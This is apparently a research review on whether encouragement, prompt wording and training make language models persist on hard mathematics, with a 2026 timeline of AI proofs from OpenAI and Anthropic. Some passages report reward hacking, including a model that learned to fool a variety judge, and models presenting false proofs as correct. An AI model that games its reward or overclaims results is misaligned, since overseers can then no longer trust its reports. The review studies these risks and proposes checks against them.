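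Extra computation explains only part of the improvement. "Okay" lengthened Olmo-3-7B's answers from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens on average, but some other openings produced answers twice that length and scored below the model's normal 42%. "Okay" also did better when the researchers cut off all answers at the same length, from 1,000 tokens upwards. It seems to make the model answer more carefully. In one comparison, 97% of answers beginning with "Okay" contained phrases about checking the work, compared with 5% of those beginning with "To".

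In a smaller test, the effect depended on timing. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to 69–71%, but inserting it at the start of any paragraph from the third to the sixth lowered accuracy to 23–30%. A short prompt may therefore do little once a model has settled into a different kind of answer, though an explicit message from a user might work better than a single word.

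These results apply mainly to base models, while most people use models whose post-training already makes good openings likely. The researchers also found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B. Its training data may have contained fewer long solutions, or they may not have tried the right opening.

### Vectors for motivation and confidence

Goedecke recommends a Substack post describing what he says was a successful attempt to extract a "motivation" vector from Qwen3.5-27B and amplify it. He gives no scores, so his description doesn't show whether the model solved more problems or only worked on them for longer.

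A similar attempt on a smaller model failed. AlexWortega (2026), in *Qwen3.5-4B Capability Vector v1*, tried to build a vector for general capability, but it brought no statistically significant improvement in about 80 runs on tasks in a computer terminal. The tasks were not mathematics, but the result shows that a vector may not do what its name suggests.

Kang, Shi and Chen (2026), in *Model Whisper*, tuned a vector to make a model put more probability on its most likely next tokens. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose by 46% relative to its starting point and Qwen3-4B's rose by 16%. The result is weak evidence that encouragement helps, because being more certain of the next token is different from being more confident in one's ability.

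### Different approaches within a model's reach

None of these experiments compares problems a model has the skills to solve with problems it doesn't. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, in an experiment on the related habit of looking for another approach.

The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on the same problems. One copy learned from answers that solved each problem in three different ways. The control copy learned from answers that used one method three times, written first in numbered steps, then mostly in equations, and then with long explanations. When asked for a single solution, the two copies were about equally accurate, at 69.0% and 68.3%, so the training had not made one better than the other at mathematics in general. They then compared the copies when each wrote three solutions per problem.

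A stronger model proposed several approaches to each problem, and the original Qwen3-4B was told to follow them one at a time. A problem counted as within Qwen3-4B's reach if at least three different approaches led it to the right answer. Another 30 problems did not meet this standard, although each had several approaches that worked for a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini.

| Problems | Gain over the control copy | 95% interval |
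|---|---|---|
| Within reach | 11.69 points | 7.32 to 16.06 |
| Beyond reach | 3.50 points | −0.42 to 7.50 |

This separates having an ability from using it. If Qwen3-4B succeeds when told which approach to take but doesn't try that approach on its own, it has the ability, and the habit of looking for alternatives can help it use it. In terms of the formula from the beginning, the training makes the model more likely to try a second approach, but this raises the score only if the model has a reasonable chance of making that approach work.

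The second interval includes zero, but it also includes a gain of seven points, so the habit may help a little with problems beyond the model's reach. The difference between the two gains is clearer, at about eight points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 14 if the two estimates are independent.

The size of the larger gain is less certain, because training may have made the control worse. On a set of olympiad problems, the copy trained on different approaches averaged 67.6% over its three solutions, compared with 55.5% for the control. But the share of problems with at least one correct solution was only slightly higher, at 69.8% compared with 65.8%, so most of the gain came from problems that the control also solved, though not in all three solutions. One of the control's three formats contained almost no explanation, and writing that way may have caused extra mistakes.

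In another experiment, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini solve each problem 16 times and took the most common answer. Spreading the attempts over four approaches instead of one raised accuracy from 65.2% to 71.6% when GPT-5.2 supplied the approaches, but only from 67.4% to 69.8% when GPT-4o-mini generated its own. Some of the larger gain therefore probably came from the stronger model's approaches.

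### Will models stop needing reassurance?

Goedecke expects the need for encouragement to disappear, just as models' reluctance to write out long lists of Tower of Hanoi moves has mostly disappeared. He argues that models are pessimistic because they learned from text written before AI could make discoveries, and that reports of AI discoveries will eventually enter the training text and correct this. Before then, models that search the web during a research task will read about such discoveries, perhaps even their own. He adds that if pessimism is one of the main obstacles, discoveries should come faster even if models stop getting better at mathematics.

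Developers could speed this up by training models on transcripts in which AI solves hard problems. Goedecke doubts that there are enough of these, since transcripts of even a thousand discoveries a year would be a tiny part of the training text. Experiments by Wu and colleagues weaken this doubt, because 343 short replies were enough to change how often a model gave up. But developers would have to add the transcripts in a separate stage of training, as the researchers did with the replies, because a thousand transcripts scattered through trillions of tokens might have no noticeable effect.

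News reports would probably have a weaker effect than transcripts. The shift in Llama-3.1-8B's questionnaire answers fell from 22.0 to 16.5 points when Wu and colleagues presented the same replies as the thoughts of someone called Sam, and to 11.2 when they presented them as examples on a worksheet. A report that some AI system has proved a theorem also describes a system other than the model being trained. It doesn't show how a model should begin its own answer to a hard problem, and the beginning of the answer made a big difference in the experiments with "Okay".

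Goedecke's prediction about web searches looks stronger because one sentence in the prompt had a larger effect than training on whether models gave up. A report the model finds while working also becomes part of the text it reads, so it could have a similar effect. To test this, researchers could give a model the same open problem with and without a page about recent AI discoveries in another field, and count the serious attempts in each case.

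### The price of confidence

More confidence can also mean more wrong answers. When the "incapable" models of Wu and colleagues said "I don't know" to questions they could answer, their caution only lost them correct answers. But the published averages imply that the gap in willingness to answer between the "incapable" and "capable" versions was about as large on the other questions, which at least one version got wrong. In Qwen3-8B, the gap was 16.7 points on questions that both versions answered correctly and about 14.6 points on the rest. The training changed how willing the models were to answer but did not make them better at telling which questions they could answer.

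To see what this could mean for research, suppose a model can solve 30 out of 1,000 open problems but can't tell which ones. Suppose also that one in ten of its failed attempts ends in a false proof that it presents as correct.

| Model | Serious attempts | Correct proofs | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 | 3 | About 10 |
| Persistent | 900 | 27 | About 87 |
| Persistent and less critical of its own work | 900 | 27 | About 175 |

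Persistence alone produces nine times as many correct proofs and nine times as many false ones. In the last row, the model presents one failure in five as a proof, which doubles the number of false proofs without adding any correct ones. Developers would therefore want a model that is willing to try but careful about what it claims. The training that Wu and colleagues used didn't separate these two traits, because the "capable" models were both less likely to give up and more confident in their answers.

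A program that checks every step of a proof can catch false proofs if someone has stated the theorem correctly in a form it can read, but it can't recover the money spent on failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 open Erdős problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark at up to $300 per attempt, or as much as $10,000 per solution. Giving up immediately on the other 66 would have saved nearly all of that money, but a model that gave up at random would also have solved fewer problems.

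Reports of AI discoveries could make this problem worse. People mostly announce successes, so a model trained on these reports may become even more overconfident than models already tend to be. Goedecke's forecast could therefore be right about reassurance even if models become worse at stopping when they should.

Confidence, as *Model Whisper* uses the term, has a different drawback. Suppose a model answers an easy problem correctly 70% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and always gives the same wrong answer to a given problem when it fails. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one makes the model more certain, which raises its success rate to 84% on the easy problem but lowers it to about 1% on the hard one. The average success rate rises slightly, but the chance of solving the hard problem at least once in 32 attempts falls from 97% to 32%.

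Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Karan and Du note in *Reasoning with Sampling* that it makes a model's answers less varied, and that given many attempts, the trained model may solve fewer problems than the base model. Lee and colleagues found a milder version of this in Qwen2.5-3B. Training raised its single-attempt accuracy on olympiad problems from 15.2% to 27.8%, but raised the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts only from 60.3% to 64.4%. The average number of different approaches in 16 correct solutions to a problem fell from 2.3 to 1.8. On open problems, where one success in many attempts is enough, this loss of variety could matter more than the gain in reliability.

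Rewarding variety directly doesn't necessarily solve this. Lee and colleagues gave the model extra reward when another language model judged its correct solutions to be different. The variety of approaches still fell during training, by 18% according to that judge and by 38% according to a second judge not used in training. The model had learned to write solutions that looked different to the first judge. A reward for persistence could go wrong in the same way, by teaching a model to write long, determined-looking transcripts without making progress.

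Developers could reduce this risk by rewarding proofs that a program has verified as correct, and by giving a smaller reward for honest reports of failure. To test the result, they could ask the model to prove a mixture of true and subtly false statements. A model that had learned useful persistence would prove more of the true statements without claiming to have proved more of the false ones.

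## From coached attempts to single prompts: research mathematics in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI researchers spent about a week retrying, correcting and selecting a model's answers to ten research problems. By October, the company had reported hundreds of results, most of which a single agent had produced from a single prompt. Models may have stopped needing help, or the prompt may have provided it. In November, however, a mathematician was again guiding a model, this time through the most famous proof of the year.

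### February: coaching by hand

First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems whose solutions had never been published. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten and believes that at least five of its proofs are probably correct. The rules ban human help, but according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), researchers sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising in an earlier attempt. They also asked it to expand or clarify parts of a proof after expert comments, and passed work between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems, they submitted the best of a few attempts.

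Little of this is pure encouragement. A suggestion to retry a particular strategy indicates which strategy is worth keeping, and a request to clarify a step shows where a reader had trouble. Choosing the best of several attempts raises the success rate without any message to the model, provided the judges recognise a correct proof. They didn't always do so. OpenAI first thought its proof for problem 2 was right and later concluded that it was wrong.

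The model was also still in training. James Lee, the OpenAI researcher who ran the first tests, says it could solve two of the problems at the start and solved at least three more as training continued, one of them two days after another. So when the model solved a problem it had failed earlier in the week, the coaching may not have contributed.

Rerunning the problems without help would have settled some of this. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, the researchers later said they had found a simple prompting strategy that gives similar results with no human involved, but they had tried it on only one of the proofs. They had also not kept clear records of the original conversations. The example prompts OpenAI published are meant to simulate what the researchers had typed by hand. Success with such prompts would show that software can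 deliver the coaching, but not that the model can solve the problems without it.

### April: one prompt from an amateur

In April, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro an open problem posed by Paul Erdős. The model produced a proof from that single prompt in 80 minutes.

The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where none divides another. Each number a in the set adds 1/(a log a) to the set's score. The set {4, 6, 9}, for example, scores about 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.32. Erdős guessed that for sets containing only large numbers, the highest possible score falls towards 1 as the numbers grow. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Jared Duker Lichtman, who had proved a related conjecture of Erdős in 2022, had tried this one and got stuck.

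Users quoted Price's prompt in *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a Hacker News discussion that pr337h4m started. Apart from the problem itself, the prompt is a few lines long, and it contains no praise or instruction to keep going. It tells the model not to search the internet, calls the task a test of how well the model can write novel and creative proofs, and asks for a full proof or disproof. It ends with a reminder that the argument may need "non-trivial, creative and novel elements".

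Each of these lines could still have helped. A web search would have shown the model that the problem was open, which is why one user in the discussion thought the ban on searching was the key. The word "test" could have suggested that the problem had an answer, since tests normally do. The request for novelty may have mattered too, because Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves, which were a slight wrong turn. GPT-5.4 Pro used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had applied to this kind of question.

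Other users then tried the same prompt. One reported that GPT-5.5 Pro proved a slightly stronger statement in 17 minutes. Another waited 20 minutes for an answer and couldn't judge whether it was right, and a third, on the free plan, didn't get close to a solution. These are anecdotes, and Price's solution was already online by then, so a model that ignored the ban on searching could have found it. But if the same prompt works on one model and fails on another, its wording alone isn't enough to produce a solution. Running GPT-5.4 Pro many times on the bare problem would be a more useful comparison.

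Price also tells the magazine that he "sometimes" gives Erdős problems to AI, so this success may have followed an unknown number of failures. The proof then needed human work. Lichtman calls the raw version "quite poor" and says it took an expert to understand its argument. He and Tao then shortened it.

### July: the cycle double cover prompt

The prompt that led GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture is much longer. The conjecture concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. A cycle is a loop in the graph, and a bridge is an edge whose removal disconnects part of the graph. According to the conjecture, every graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles that uses each edge exactly twice. In the graph of a cube's corners and edges, the borders of the six faces form such a collection, because every edge lies between two faces. Many graphs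 can't be drawn with such neat faces, so the general case is much harder.

OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* runs to about 690 words:

| Part of the prompt | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Definitions and the exact statement to prove | 160 words |
| Instruction to assume that a proof exists | 12 words |
| List of partial results that don't count | 55 words |
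| How to organise up to 64 agents | 240 words |
| How to check the agents' work | 65 words |
| When the model may stop | 110 words |
| Limits on web search | 45 words |

None of this is praise, and the prompt never describes the model as capable, although Scientific American summed up the trick as telling the AI to believe in itself. The prompt also instructs the model to reject "vague optimism" from its agents. Encouragement makes up a little over a sixth of the text if it includes the instruction to assume a proof exists and the rules about not giving up.

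The instruction to assume that a proof exists differs from "You can do this" because it implies something about the mathematics, namely that the conjecture is true and provable. As The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* points out, it also rules out the model's most likely honest answer, that the problem is open. The limits on web search have the same effect, since they stop the model from looking up whether the conjecture is open. Price's prompt similarly banned searching and mentioned a test, so both prompts make an unsolved problem look like an exercise with a solution.

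OpenAI couldn't have known that this assumption was correct. In the same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. A model told to assume that the conjecture could be proved would have spent its time on an impossible task. Price's request for a "proof or disproof" avoids this risk.

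The longest part of the prompt is about organisation. The main agent has to start its helpers on very different approaches, keep a register of the ideas in use, and avoid telling most of them which approach currently looks best. It may let them share ideas only after each has developed its own. Suppose one approach in 20 leads to a proof and each agent picks its approach at random. With 64 independent agents, the chance that at least one picks the right approach is 96% (1 − 0.95⁶⁴). If all 64 follow the first agent's choice, the chance is 5%. Copies of one model tend to choose similar approaches, so instructions to try different ones could matter more than reassurance.

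The checking instructions contain some mathematics. They list mistakes specific to this conjecture, such as accepting a loop that uses the same edge twice or assuming a statement equivalent to the conjecture. The list doesn't reveal a proof, but whoever wrote it knew how attempts at this problem usually go wrong.

The prompt's rules about stopping contradict each other. One allows the model to report its strongest proved result and the remaining gap if no complete proof survives, but a later one forbids it to return a partial result or a missing lemma. A model that failed to find a proof would have had no clearly permitted answer, and only the checking instructions would have discouraged it from presenting a false one.

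Finally, the prompt tells the model to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. The run took just under one hour, so this rule never kept the model from quitting, though it may have led the model to plan a larger search from the start. Even in an hour, 64 agents can do up to 64 hours of work.

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, thinks the problem suited a machine that could keep trying. He calls the proof short and elementary, traces its main ideas to a 1983 paper, and suspects that the key step was a small, counterintuitive change to an obvious approach. A person might have tried the obvious version, seen it fail and moved on. Bloom's explanation does not involve missing knowledge. If he is right, the conjecture was within the model's reach, and habits such as trying one more variation could determine whether it found a proof. He also expects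 only a small proportion of open problems to be like this.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun with a shorter prompt. The experiment would still be fair, because GPT-5.6 Sol's weights predate the proof and the model couldn't look it up with web search turned off. Researchers could start with the 160 words that state the problem, run them many times with the same 64 agents and the same amount of computation, and then add one part of the prompt at a time. If the problem statement alone worked even occasionally, the other 530 words weren't necessary, though they may have helped. Epoch AI may produce something similar for other problems. It runs each system four times on its open problems, and in *About FrontierMath* (2026) it says it hopes to copy techniques from recent AI discoveries and see what they add.

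### August: two days of "keep going"

Live encouragement was still common at Anthropic in the summer. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. A footnote adds that the prompt used on the Jacobian conjecture included similar encouragement.

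The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The ones that matter lie in a strip where a coordinate called the real part is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis says that they all lie on the middle line, at ½. Claude has not proved the hypothesis, but it has proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%.

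By Anthropic's account, Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. His messages were mostly variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself", and Anthropic thinks they helped Claude overcome some initial scepticism.

A longer account, Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, complicates this. Claude wrote it from its own logs, with no human editing. In the opening message, the human told the model to resume its earlier work and trust its own capability. The coordinator, the copy that directed the others, went through 106 ideas left over from the earlier session and found that none was a partial proof. It replied that this was "not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder". It was right about those ideas, because nothing from that session was used in the new result.

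When the human pressed it to attack the problem anyway, the coordinator did so but became no more optimistic. It called one approach a "moonshot" before trying it. When the human read a run of failures as momentum, it corrected that impression. When one of its agents claimed to have proved that half of the zeros lie on the line, it first judged the claim probably wrong and sent the proof to three critical referees. So the messages seem to have made the model willing to try without making it believe it would succeed, which is close to the mixture of persistence and caution that developers would want.

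The human also did more than encourage:

| What the human asked for | What followed |
|---|---|
| Work on new frontiers, with a few mathematical suggestions | Thirteen lines of attack, none of which led to a proof |
| The steps that would bring a proof closer, then all of them at once | An obstacle that the coordinator set aside for twelve hours |
| "More ideas and directions", about 21 hours in | A plan that used the obstacle, and a proof for one half of the zeros |
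| A push to two thirds | A proof for two thirds, after about three more hours |

Only the suggestions in the first row contained mathematics, and they did not help. But asking for new directions is more specific than "keep going", and two thirds is a definite target. If software had sent "continue" at the same moments, the coordinator might have stayed on its old routes. It might also have worked just as well, because the successful idea came from something the model had already found. Anthropic could test this by restarting the session from the 21-hour point many times with each message.

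The number of attempts mattered too. Thirty of the 60 agents tried ideas that failed or went unused, and only two produced the core of the proof. This is a reason to doubt that any single message was decisive, although there would probably have been fewer attempts without the messages.

In a different kind of project from the same month, Claude spent eleven days translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic reports that people occasionally offered encouragement or commented on priorities, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The staff evidently thought such messages were worth sending, but the project had no comparison run without them.

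### Ten results without prompts

OpenAI disclosed much less about coaching in its August release. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced that an early version of the company's Astra model had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. OpenAI published proofs and a reconstruction of how the model had reached them, but not the prompts or the number of problems on which the model had failed. Willison (2026) complained about both omissions in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

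theHigherGeometer (2026), a user on Mathstodon, a social network, repeats a rumour from a blog's unnamed sources that OpenAI tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, which would be a success rate of 2%. Willison reports OpenAI's figure of less than $2,000 per problem, but Harvey (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* that the roughly $2,000 covers only successful solutions. If the rumour is true and failures cost as much as successes, each solution cost up to $100,000, about as much as Anthropic's week of work on AES.

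### October: 372 results

Two months later, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to the company, most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. In September, it had used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the October results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation each, a little over twice as long as Price's model worked in April.

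The 722 math papers OpenAI published are the year's best evidence that models can do research mathematics without supervision. The model worked on about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), too many for anyone to monitor each run and send "believe in yourself" at the right moment. If the model had given up on open problems as readily as Claude Mythos Preview did on AES, and had needed a personal reply to continue, it would have produced far fewer results.

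But a single prompt can contain a lot of encouragement. The cycle double cover prompt was also a single prompt, and it told the model in several ways not to give up. A company that has learned which lines help can paste them above 4,000 problems as easily as above one. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI published prompts and short summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. Even if those ten prompts contained no encouragement, they would account for less than 3% of the successes and none of the failures.

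The model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, which Leech and colleagues compare with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two sets of problems were different, so the lower rate is not evidence that the model had become worse, or that it did worse because nobody was coaching it. The same model with the same prompt could produce both rates if it solved 60% of the easier open problems and 5% of the harder ones. It would score about 45% on a set in which 73% of the problems were of the easier kind, and about 9% on a set in which only 8% were.

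OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 results as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems it tried, and says another 27% of the results settle special cases. Within days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results.

If the failed runs took as long as the successful ones, the model ran for about 32 hours per result (4,000 × 3 ÷ 372), not three. A user with one particular problem can't expect three hours and a good prompt to be enough.

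Of the 372 results, 78 are counterexamples, which show that a general statement is false. The assumption in the cycle double cover prompt, that a proof of the conjecture exists, would therefore have been wrong for many of the problems. If OpenAI kept a similar line, it must have worded it more neutrally, or the model must have ignored it in those cases.

In one of the most important results, the model proved that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are arranged symmetrically, so this also rules out real parts below 1/8 and excludes a quarter of the critical strip. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a sliver that narrows higher up the strip. OpenAI says the result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computation. It may also have needed more human guidance.

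### November: the Riemann hypothesis with a guide

On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checking programs, which accepted every step.

The discovery took more than a single prompt, and Alpöge's help was not mainly encouragement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's letter about it. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas, both present in what he calls a toy setting, a much simpler situation than the real problem. He writes that he "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting", after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

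Alpöge gives one example of what Claude contributed. The proof adapts an older argument for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. That argument relies on counting some points several times over, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed using √X steps for a sum over the numbers up to X, or about 1,000 steps for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expects this proposal to astonish other mathematicians.

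Alpöge's part resembles Lupsasca's use of flat space before the black hole equation. In both cases, an expert chose a simpler problem to start from so that its solution would carry over. But Lupsasca already knew the answer to the hard problem, while Alpöge was still looking for it and so couldn't have picked his simpler problem by working backwards from the proof. This is better evidence that a well-chosen simpler problem can help with an open one. It is still one case, and the account of who did what is Alpöge's own.

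It is tempting to compare this with August, when Claude attempted the same hypothesis and failed:

| | August | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Unreleased Claude | Unreleased OpenAI model | Claude |
| Known human part | Encouragement and targets from a non-mathematician | Not the standard single prompt | Mathematical guidance from an expert |
| Result | At least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line | No zero has a real part above 7/8 | All the zeros lie on the line |

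In the table, expert guidance succeeded where encouragement had failed, but the available mathematics had also changed between the attempts. Alpöge's timeline of the advances that led to the proof starts with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends on November 16, so Claude could build on work that hadn't existed in August. The model may also have been stronger. Separating these causes would require giving the August version of Claude the toy setting and the October results, and giving the November version only "keep going".

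Models evidently remained pessimistic about the problem to the end. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, he quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who shares Goedecke's view that models underestimate themselves because they learned from older text. Anthropic suggests a similar cause for Claude's scepticism in August.

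People were hardly better informed, though. Williams writes that skilled forecasters had given only a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems, a famous group that includes the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year. Claude's forecast was therefore overconfident but not absurd. It also didn't harm the proof. A model can consider success very unlikely and still do the work, as the coordinator did in August, so developers don't necessarily have to correct the pessimism to get models to attempt such problems.

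### Less coaching, or coaching in a different place

Over the year, people's messages during the work did not simply become rarer:

| Month | Work | Messages after the first prompt | What others can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | First Proof | Retries, requests to clarify | Imitations of the messages |
| April | Price's Erdős problem | None | The prompt and conversation |
| July | Cycle double cover | None reported | The full prompt |
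| August | Zeros of the zeta function | Encouragement, suggestions and targets | An account written by the model |
| August | OpenAI's ten results | Unknown | Proofs and reconstructed reasoning |
| October | OpenAI's 372 results | None for most | Ten prompts and ten summaries |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | Mathematical guidance | The Lean proof and Alpöge's letter |

The single prompts of April and July came before the two days of encouragement in August, and the approach varied by company as much as by date. OpenAI put rules about stopping in the prompt, while Anthropic's staff typed reassurance during the run. Each company may simply have kept using what had worked before. A team's choice to keep sending encouraging messages, or to stop, therefore doesn't show whether its current or earlier models needed them.

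The problems also differ. A single prompt was enough for several hundred open problems of mixed difficulty, but the two largest advances on the Riemann hypothesis both involved more than that. This could mean that models still need help at the limit of their ability, and that the limit has moved. It could also mean that famous problems attract more attention and people want to take part. For example, Alpöge would probably have worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis whether or not Claude needed his help.

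Models and computation also improved during the year, so the results can't show what the prompts contributed. GPT-5.4 Pro ran alone for 80 minutes in April, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra used 64 agents in July, and a stronger unreleased model needed about three hours of ordinary computation per result in October. Nobody outside the companies knows how often a plain prompt failed before a longer one worked, or how often the longer one failed too.

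OpenAI could have answered part of the question in October with almost no extra work. It had about 4,000 problems and a success rate of about 9%. It could have randomly assigned half of the problems to a prompt with the usual lines about effort and persistence, and the other half to a prompt that only stated the problem. Each prompt would have had about 2,000 problems, and by the formula used earlier for comparing two prompts, about 1,640 each is enough to detect a difference between 9% and 12%. If the success rates had been similar, OpenAI could have concluded that the extra lines had little effect on its newest model. A second run with an older model would then have shown whether they had ever been necessary.
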